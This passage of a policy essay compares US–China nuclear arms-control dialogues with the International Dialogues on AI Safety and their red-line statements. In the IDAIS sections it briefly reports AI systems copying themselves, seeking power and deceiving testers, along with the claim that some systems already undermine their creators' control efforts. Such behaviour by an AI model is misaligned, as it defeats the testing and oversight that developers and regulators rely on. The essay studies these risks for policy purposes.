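Zhu first had to get clearance from the Central Military Commission, the body that controls China's armed forces. A CISAC delegation then met six Chinese specialists in Beijing on 7 and 8 October 1988. The specialists reported to Zhu every night, and he suggested what they should ask and say. Panofsky tried to brief Zhu at the closing banquet, but Zhu showed little interest, presumably because he already knew what had happened.

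The talks lapsed after the Tiananmen Square killings of June 1989 and resumed in California in October 1991. Zhu led the Chinese side, now called the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control. The two committees were still meeting decades later. CISAC relied on private foundations for funding, while the Chinese members were all government employees.

Some of the discussion was technical enough to change how an American might judge a treaty. In 1988 Hu Side, a weapons designer, explained why a 10-kiloton limit on tests would do little to restrain weapons design. A hydrogen bomb uses a smaller fission bomb, the primary, to ignite its main fuel. Hu said the primary was the major problem for designers and usually yielded less than 10 kilotons, so designers could keep testing it under the limit.

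Panofsky thought the talks had probably helped persuade China to give up its claimed right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for purposes such as excavation, and to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. Garwin credited them with contributing to China's signature of the comprehensive test ban in 1996. The evidence for these claims is thin. He Zuoxiu, a Chinese participant who had favoured peaceful explosions, changed his mind, but he said this was because he feared pollution, not because Panofsky had convinced him. Chinese negotiators kept demanding the right to such explosions until June 1996. China also had other reasons to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty: it wanted to repair its reputation after Tiananmen, and France had announced that it would join, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty.

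Zhu's group also used its knowledge of arms control to help China's weapons programme. When a complete test ban began to look likely in 1992, Zhu and his colleagues persuaded the government to hurry through another series of tests, partly to perfect smaller warheads. China conducted the last one on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium within hours. AI talks could cause a similar rush, since a developer who learns that a limit is coming has a reason to train its largest models before the limit takes effect.

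### The weapons laboratories and the Cox Report

The CISAC talks also helped start direct exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories. Americans from the laboratories first visited Chinese weapons facilities in 1991, and formal exchanges began in 1994. These were official contacts, and the directors of the main American laboratories led the delegations. In the largest project, the Americans supplied sensors and computers for a joint demonstration of how to guard and account for nuclear materials.

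In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing secrets about seven American warheads. That month American aircraft also bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called an accident. *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler 2014) describes a dinner that Hu Side, by then head of China's weapons laboratories, gave for visiting American scientists. He opened it with a rehearsed speech denouncing the report and the bombing, and told his guests that the two events had probably damaged the exchanges permanently.

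He was largely right. Li (2011), a physicist who had worked in China's nuclear weapons institutes, wrote that Beijing would resume the laboratory exchanges only if Washington formally acknowledged their benefits. In 2017 China was still asking for that acknowledgment, along with an apology for the Cox Report, and Congress still refused. The scandal did much less damage to unofficial contact. Chinese weapons scientists kept meeting their American counterparts at other conferences, and CISAC's talks continued.

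Li also reports that Chinese institutes sent young scientists in these years to study arms control at Princeton, MIT, Stanford and the Sandia weapons laboratory. By 2011 most of them had important roles in China's nuclear dialogues with other countries. This is the best-supported achievement of the Chinese talks, though training people who could discuss arms control with Americans did not necessarily make the Chinese government want it.

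### The Pentagon-funded talks

The longest experiment with Track 1.5 talks grew out of meetings that began in January 2000, according to CSIS (2006), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency started paying for them in 2004. Until 2019 they usually took place twice a year, once in Beijing and once in Hawaii. Serving officials and officers joined academics and retired generals. Two institutes organised the Chinese side, one with ties to the armed forces and the other to the foreign ministry. About 85 people attended the Beijing meeting of November 2013.

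Two studies assess the series. Wheeler wrote his for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had helped to organise the early meetings. Santoro and Gromoll, who wrote *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020), had both taken part for years, Santoro as an organiser, and the agency that funded the talks also sponsored their review. All three had reasons to find the talks worthwhile, so their accounts of what went wrong are more convincing than their praise.

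Santoro and Gromoll report that the two sides needed four or five years to understand each other's basic terms. "Deterrence" sounded to the Chinese like blackmail, so they were alarmed to hear that the United States wanted to strengthen it. Americans used "strategic stability" to mean that neither side had a reason to strike first or build more weapons. The Chinese took it to mean the whole balance of power, and suspected a plan to stop China's rise. To address the same problem, CISAC and its Chinese partners published a bilingual glossary of about 1,000 terms in 2008. Chinese participants later said it had encouraged their government to lead work on a similar glossary for the five recognised nuclear powers. Wheeler could not tell whether it had cleared up any misunderstanding of American policy.

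The most valuable discovery was that some Chinese participants thought destroying American satellites early in a war would de-escalate it, because American forces depended on them and would have to retreat. The Americans replied that such an attack could even bring a nuclear response, which seemed to astonish the Chinese. A mistake like that could start a war, so correcting it may have justified the cost of the meetings.

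The Americans also learned that Chinese experts disagreed about whether China would keep its promise never to use nuclear weapons first if conventional missiles were destroying its nuclear force. They found out that China worried that interceptors on American ships near the US coast might stop its long-range missiles. Few Americans had thought about this, because the navy did not normally plan to station its ships there.

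But participants spent much of each meeting repeating familiar statements. Wheeler lists the usual Chinese complaints, about missile defence, arms sales to Taiwan and American double standards, and says the American organisers called them "boilerplate". He found that understanding grew slowly over many meetings, and that China could still conceal whatever it chose. No American office kept track of what participants learned across the dialogues, so even modest ideas seldom reached anyone who could act on them.

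Chinese experts now made much the same argument that the Americans Gell-Mann and Ruina had made to the Soviets in India in 1964, that missile defences would force the other side to build more missiles. The Americans answered that their defences were too limited to stop a Chinese attack. Senior members of the American delegation accepted in private that China could already retaliate against the United States, but said that no president could admit this to Congress or to allies such as Japan. The Chinese had therefore persuaded their listeners of an important point without changing American policy, so the method's failure in these years was partly American.

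Santoro and Gromoll credit the talks with helping to build an epistemic community of American and Chinese strategists. Calling them that is generous by Haas's definition, because the members did not agree on what they wanted their governments to do.

### The missing official talks

The American government had hoped that the unofficial meetings would lead to official ones. Bush and Hu Jintao agreed to a nuclear dialogue in 2006, but it achieved little. The Chinese security scholar Zhang (2024) says the two armed forces held one meeting in Washington in 2008 and then stopped because China objected to American arms sales to Taiwan. In 2010 China declined an official briefing on the new American nuclear policy.

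The unofficial talks may have made official ones less necessary for Beijing. When the United States planned to deploy the THAAD missile defence system in South Korea, China turned down an official technical briefing, but its experts received one at a Track 1.5 meeting and asked detailed questions. Chinese participants eventually told the Americans that a successful Track 1.5 made official talks unnecessary. The Americans warned that they might stop funding the talks, and did so after the Chinese failed to host a meeting in Beijing in 2018 or 2019. In a later paper, *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, Santoro insisted that unofficial talks should work towards official ones and never replace them.

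Officials finally met in Washington on 6 November 2023, shortly before Biden and Xi met in California. Mallory Stewart of the State Department led the Americans, and Sun Xiaobo, the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese. By the following May, American officials were complaining that Beijing had neither agreed to a second meeting nor replied in substance to their proposals. In July 2024 China suspended the talks, blaming arms sales to Taiwan. In August 2025 Trump said he wanted to discuss nuclear cuts with Russia and China, and China's foreign ministry called it unreasonable and unrealistic to ask China to join. The American and Chinese governments had not resumed their own talks by the end of that year.

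Track II talks did better. In March 2024, scholars and retired officers from both countries met in Shanghai, at a meeting Santoro organised on the American side. Reuters reported that the Chinese participants said they were sure China could win a war over Taiwan without using nuclear weapons.

### China's smaller arsenal

Chinese officials have usually said that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China joins them in arms control. When Panofsky visited in 1988, the United States had more than 50 warheads for every Chinese one. By late 2023, the American and Russian arsenals were each about nine times as large as China's, according to Kimball (2023).

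The gap in arsenal size does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because China did not become more willing to talk as the gap narrowed. It changed its conditions instead. In 1982 it asked the superpowers to stop testing and producing nuclear weapons and to cut their arsenals by half. In 1988 it wanted further "drastic reductions", and in 1995 it added an end to missile defences and a joint promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Later it said only that it would join when conditions were ripe. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, and a country expanding that fast may prefer to negotiate later, from a stronger position.

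This obstacle should matter less for AI, because the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. But China is further behind in advanced chips, and in Geneva in 2024 its officials wanted the United States to lift its export limits. As with its earlier demand for deep nuclear cuts, China wanted the stronger country to give something up first.

### Secrecy as protection

China's belief that secrecy protects its missiles explains its behaviour better. Suppose a country hides *M* missiles among *H* places, and an attacker can destroy *A* of those places but has to guess which ones to hit. The number of missiles that survive is, on average,

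*S* = *M* × (1 − *A*/*H*)

If 50 missiles are hidden among 500 places and the attacker can destroy 400 of those places, ten missiles survive to retaliate. If the attacker knew where all 50 were, it could aim eight weapons at each. Hiding the total also helps, because an attacker who thinks there may be 150 missiles has to fear 30 survivors instead of ten. The United States loses much less than China would by publishing its numbers, because it has many more warheads and keeps many of them on submarines.

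This fits what happened in the dialogues, where Chinese participants talked at length about doctrine but refused to give numbers. One compared the Americans asking questions to a house guest who asks to see the bedroom and then looks in the closets. Several later said China might accept checks on specific points in a negotiated agreement more easily than general openness. The Soviet Union had made a similar change when it accepted inspectors in 1987, but it had as many weapons as the United States and so had less to fear from having them counted.

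No government needs this kind of secrecy about AI models to deter an attack, and Chinese companies that publish their models' weights let anyone test them. But both countries have other secrets, such as training methods, and China would not want inspectors to count smuggled chips. American companies would be just as reluctant to open their data centres, so for AI this obstacle would come from both sides.

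### Distance from decisions

Zhu Guangya ran much of China's weapons programme and could take an argument to its military leaders. The Chinese participants in the Pentagon-funded talks were mostly further from power, and Wheeler says China was reluctant to send its best-informed strategists. By the mid-2010s, several Chinese participants openly favoured official talks. One told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us", meaning the experts.

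China joined its two main nuclear treaties in Zhu's time, which suggests that access mattered. But those treaties did not require China to reveal how many weapons it had, so they were also easier for its leaders to accept. Better access in later years did not help much. In the late 2000s, officers from China's missile force sat silently against the wall at the dialogues. They later joined the table and presented papers, but Beijing still refused official talks. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) argues that past progress did not come from Chinese experts learning to think like Americans. If so, training more Chinese experts would not have been enough.

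Chinese AI scientists may be as far from decision-making as the nuclear experts. But Xi has already approved official talks on AI, so unlike the nuclear experts, the AI scientists do not have to persuade a leader to begin.

### Taiwan

The dispute over Taiwan helps explain when official contacts broke down, but it is a weaker explanation for why China resisted them. China cited arms sales to Taiwan when it stopped the military talks after 2008 and the arms control talks in 2024, but the 2024 talks had already stalled. For several years before 2016, Taiwan hardly came up at the Track 1.5 meetings, yet China still refused official talks. The unofficial meetings usually went ahead with little delay after an arms sale.

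A dispute over Taiwan could disrupt AI talks just as easily, and perhaps more easily, because factories on the island make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Judging by the nuclear talks, Beijing would probably cancel official meetings first and let scientists keep meeting. It might also make exceptions for statements that commit it to little, as it did for the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which it joined four months after suspending the arms control talks.

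## AI safety dialogues modelled on Pugwash since 2023

The US and China held no official AI talks for more than two years after the Geneva meeting of May 2024, but scientists kept meeting. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) brought Chinese and Western researchers together five times between October 2023 and April 2026. The organisers copied the small size and private discussions of the early Pugwash meetings. They also invited AI company employees and have relied more than Pugwash did on detailed public recommendations.

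### The 2023 design report

Fynn Heide, one of the organisers, co-wrote Guest and colleagues' report on how to run such meetings. They published it on 31 October 2023, the day the scientists released the first IDAIS statement, so Heide was organising a dialogue while writing the advice. He and Conor McGurk later founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page on FAR.AI's website, the Forum also does research and advises other groups working on international AI cooperation.

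Guest and colleagues looked for past meetings at which people from hostile countries tried to reduce the danger from a powerful technology. They relied most on Pugwash, partly because historians had written so much about it. Their other cases were the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where biologists proposed safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms, and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. They also used handbooks on Track II talks, most of which concern violent conflicts, and their own experience, though they admitted they had done little work on AI safety dialogues.

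| Advice | Pugwash experience | IDAIS practice |
|---|---|---|
| Take money from non-partisan donors | Eaton's sympathies cost Pugwash credibility in Washington | Takes no money from AI companies |
| Investigate together instead of negotiating | The idea of a scientific community helped goodwill survive bad periods | Discusses technical and policy questions, then drafts a joint text |
| Keep private who said what | Organisers thought this essential for frank talk | Publishes the signatories' names but not the discussion |
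| Leave time for social contact | A busy social programme gave people more chances to talk informally | Meets for two to four days, the first time at a country house |
| Invite third countries | Scientists came from both blocs and from neither | Includes people from Britain, Canada and Singapore |

Guest and colleagues based their advice about third countries more on general reasoning than on Pugwash. They thought a wider group would make the meeting feel less like a contest between two rivals, but could also put China at a disadvantage, because most countries with leading AI experts are American allies. Apart from the United States and China, India was the only one of the ten countries that had published the most AI research that was not a clear American ally.

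They also warned that talking about very dangerous AI can make people want to build it first, a reaction they had seen in colleagues. To reduce this risk, they advised organisers to keep military uses of AI in the background, since participants would tend to see one side's military gain as the other's loss.

The paper concedes that a case from decades ago may no longer apply, and that Chinese scientists took little part in Pugwash. It suggests that the Soviet Union may still be a better guide to today's China than Cold War China is. That may be true, but the US–China nuclear dialogues are a closer precedent because they involved the same two countries. The paper, which is short, lists them among the cases it leaves out and uses them only for a tip about glossaries. Their results were more discouraging, so the paper gives readers too hopeful a picture of what such meetings can do.

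### Oxford and Beijing

More than 20 scientists and policy experts met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). (Gardels wrongly puts the meeting at Bletchley Park.) The conveners were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Russell's research centre, CHAI, lists 19 signatories of the statement, four of whom worked in China.

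The signatories believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of ability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted operators to immediately shut down any system that crossed a "red line", along with all its copies. The statement did not define the red lines, and nobody knows how to shut down every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

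The second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, co-hosted by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, defined red lines for AI development. About half of the signatories worked in China, including the founder of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. No employee of OpenAI or Anthropic signed. Both companies had taken part in the Geneva talks run by the Shaikh Group, which included no large Chinese company.

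In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed five limits:

- No AI system should be able to make copies of itself, or improve itself, unless people expressly approve and help.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
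- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The limit on deception protects the other four, because a model that can deceive its testers can pass any test they set. Terms such as "unduly" and "substantially" are open to dispute, and the signatories accepted that researchers would have to turn the limits into measurable tests before any model approached them. They put the burden of proof on developers and wanted countries to make market access depend on whether a developer's home country had adequate rules, as judged by an international audit.

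The signatories wrote that scientific and governmental coordination had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. This gives the scientists more credit than the evidence supports. The most dangerous moment, the Cuban missile crisis, came before any of the treaties attributed to the scientists' talks, and Kennedy and Khrushchev ended it by negotiating with each other.

### Venice

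In September 2024 the group met in Venice to work out how to enforce the red lines. According to the organisers' release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, they drafted a statement in the first half of the meeting and then presented it to policy experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed the statement.

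IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals. National safety authorities would agree on how to register models, report incidents and respond to emergencies. Developers would have to make a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use. International funds would pay for independent research on safety and verification.

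Safety cases would reverse the usual way of testing AI, in which evaluators look for dangerous abilities and the developer can release the model if they find none. Under the Venice proposal, governments would set early-warning thresholds for a model's abilities. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing. Once a model crossed them, governments could require the developer to convince independent experts that it is safe before training it further or releasing it.

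A strict version of the Venice rules might have required Anthropic to hold back models that METR's reviewers considered probably safe, because the reviewers found the company's argument inadequate. Supporters would answer that "probably safe" is not good enough when the possible harm is so large, and regulators take the same view of nuclear reactors.

The verification funds most closely resemble the joint measurements of the 1980s. The signatories wanted researchers in several countries to develop and try to break the same methods, so that a government could check a developer's test results, and perhaps one day another government's claims, without learning their secrets. They noted that trusted verification had allowed rivals to make agreements before. But they do not seem to have agreed on how much money to ask for. In the text Gardels published, the funds would eventually equal a third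 of spending on AI research and development, while in another published version they would equal only "a significant fraction". Either would be far more than governments now spend on the subject.

### Shanghai

The fourth meeting, co-hosted by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory from 22 to 25 July 2025, dealt with deception. The best-known participant was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety group, lists Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, among the signatories. IDAIS has kept some contact with StepFun and Zhipu, both of which American agencies accused of distillation after the meeting.

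The Shanghai statement repeated the calls for safety assurance and red lines and added a call for research on systems that are safe by design. Its main novelty was its evidence about existing systems. Concordia AI observes that the earlier statements had treated loss of control largely as a future danger, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". This claim fits the experiments described in the Singapore Consensus, but it could alarm readers too much, because the models still lacked the abilities they would need to escape.

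### London

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, with an Oxford University institute as co-host. The subject was now people who misuse AI. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) gives the central forecast, that by April 2027 people with few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed.

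The signatories asked governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other essential systems, and to build their own capacity to test models for hacking ability. A model above an agreed threshold would go first to trusted defenders, who could fix the flaws it found before attackers used them. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" to require such tests and delays because they no longer thought voluntary promises were enough.

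They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. In two years, they said, leading models had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to beating them at laboratory troubleshooting and planning experiments. They recommended requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. For open-weight models, they suggested removing hazardous biological information from the training data, since a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it, but they admitted that this would only be a temporary measure.

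This took them into the dispute over open-weight models that the Singapore Consensus had avoided. A rule delaying the release of such models would affect Chinese companies most, yet Yao and Zhang both signed. At least on paper, the group shared the kind of policy aim that Haas expected of an epistemic community.

In London, the signatories also retreated from the earlier red lines. They said some models could already carry out attacks that had once taken specialists weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Those models had arguably crossed the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. The Oxford signatories had wanted any such system shut down immediately, but in London they asked for controlled access and never mentioned red lines. That was probably realistic, because companies and governments would not have given up their best models, and defenders needed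 them too. But it also suggests that red lines without government backing can be relaxed when a useful product crosses them.

The new subject followed the 2023 advice about military topics. The statement concerns terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors, so neither country had to discuss its own hackers. Both governments could support it more easily than a warning about loss of control. That risk appears only at the end, as a further danger.

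The official English and Chinese versions of the London statement differ slightly. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints them together. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English version, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. The main recommendation in Chinese is that states commit to working together against the threats, while in English it is only that they commit to "prevention efforts". These are small slips in a statement of principle, but similar ones in a treaty could cause a serious dispute.

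### Other dialogues and Pugwash itself

Concordia AI has counted twelve unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. IDAIS has the clearest link to Pugwash, which rests on Heide's report and Gardels's comparison, although the Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements do not mention Pugwash by name. Other talks draw on different traditions. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue resembles the Dartmouth task forces, and the Shaikh Group came to AI from mediating in the Middle East. Bengio and colleagues describe the Singapore meetings as a way to set research priorities and attract funding for them, so they are closer to an ordinary scientific conference.

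A count of twelve overstates how many separate channels exist, because some of the same institutions and people take part in several of them. On the sidelines of the July 2025 conference in Shanghai, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it, as Guest and colleagues had recommended for IDAIS. This kind of narrow, practical meeting may be more useful to officials setting up an incident channel than another statement of principles.

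Pugwash still meets too, though Guest and colleagues think it had far more influence during the Cold War. It is interested in AI mainly because of its concern with nuclear weapons. In July 2025 its secretary general, the Argentine physicist Karen Hallberg, took part in an assembly of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts in Chicago that called for meaningful human control over nuclear command as armed forces adopt AI. Biden and Xi had affirmed much the same principle eight months earlier. On AI, Pugwash is therefore closer to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue than to the series modelled on Pugwash itself.

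### Access and influence

IDAIS has had better access to Chinese officials than to American ones. It has met twice in China and never in the United States. In Beijing the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name them. The series' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, says that in Shanghai they again met senior officials and technology executives. The organisers' accounts of the first four meetings mention no similar session with the American administration.

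Hinton and Yao also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member, in July 2025. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also attended. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control with officials during the visit, but the official summaries do not list the risks they discussed. The scientists reached powerful people, but a courtesy meeting with famous foreigners offers much less access than Velikhov had to Gorbachev.

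Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the conveners, said after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as "a critical and credible source of references" for their policies. He did not name any of these policies. The World Economic Forum (2025) pointed to the Beijing statement in an article on red lines, but the Forum does not make policy for any country.

Similar wording can also mislead. The signatories at Oxford and Venice called AI *safety* a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits when someone makes AI safer. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025, as published by the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, calls AI itself an international public good. That is an argument for sharing the technology with poorer countries, and a government could accept it without slowing AI development.

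The dialogues are more likely to have influenced the risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets red lines and earlier warning levels for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication, and the laboratory used it to assess 18 models. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, and the laboratory helped host the Shanghai dialogue. But Concordia AI notes that Western companies had already published similar frameworks, so the laboratory could have copied those without attending any dialogue.

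The links to China's AI safety body are mostly personal. Yao and Yi Zeng, who help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, have both signed IDAIS statements. The association appeared in February 2025, five months after the Venice group had asked governments to support such bodies, but Britain and the United States had set up their own institutes by then, which gave China reason enough to want a counterpart. On 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, the association held a public session with Hinton, Yao and Bengio. According to Secrss, a Chinese security news site, the state think tank CAICT helped present a revised set of voluntary safety commitments at the session. Two CAICT employees had just signed the Shanghai statement. The revised commitments include taking part in international dialogue on safety, but they do not define the frontier risks that companies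 promise to prevent.

Joint research has made the least progress. The Beijing signatories had asked to exchange visiting researchers and hold more technical workshops, and in March 2026 Heide took a delegation to Tsinghua for a seminar with Yao and his colleagues. IDAIS has announced nothing comparable to the seismic stations in Kazakhstan. In August 2026 the Tsinghua scholar Dong was still urging Chinese and American scientists, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, to decide together what evidence a developer should provide before releasing a system. Dong thinks they should develop ways to check each other's claims before they try to build political trust. The Venice signatories had asked for much the same research two years earlier.

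### People who already agree

About half of the 19 people who signed at Oxford signed again in both Beijing and Venice. The conveners had all warned about extreme risks, and anyone who thought such risks were fanciful would have had little reason to come. A sceptical official could therefore dismiss the statements as the opinion of a like-minded group. The 2023 advice encouraged this kind of selection. Guest and colleagues wanted participants with varied views about the other country, so that both hawks and doves would attend, but did not ask for varied views about the danger of AI.

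Defenders can reply that Pugwash started the same way. The 22 scientists at the first conference in 1957 were answering an appeal that described hydrogen bombs as a threat to the human race, and their critics in the Senate also thought they were unrepresentative. Agreement on the danger gave the scientists a reason to keep meeting while they argued about what to do.

Soviet and American scientists argued with each other at Pugwash. Millionshchikov came to the 1964 conference in India convinced that missile defence would protect Soviet cities, and the Americans had something to gain by changing his mind. The Soviet authorities chose their delegates for their own purposes, so some were bound to defend policies the Americans opposed. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) publishes only what its members agree on, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone there has changed a colleague's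 mind. Some participants at Oxford did not sign the statement, though they may have had to consider their employers as well as their own opinions.

The company signatories are the most promising exception. Zhipu and StepFun compete with American developers and could lose customers if there were limits on publishing models, so a signature from someone at these companies after a real argument means more than a professor's. So far, no published evidence links a signature to a change in what any of these companies built or released.

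Even a meeting of like-minded people can correct a false belief about the other country. Guest and colleagues feared that developers in each country might skip safety measures because they assumed the other side would never take any. In 2023, an American who believed that nobody in China worried about loss of control could learn otherwise from the signatures of Yao and Zeng. Such meetings are less useful for correcting that belief now that Xi has also warned publicly about loss of control.
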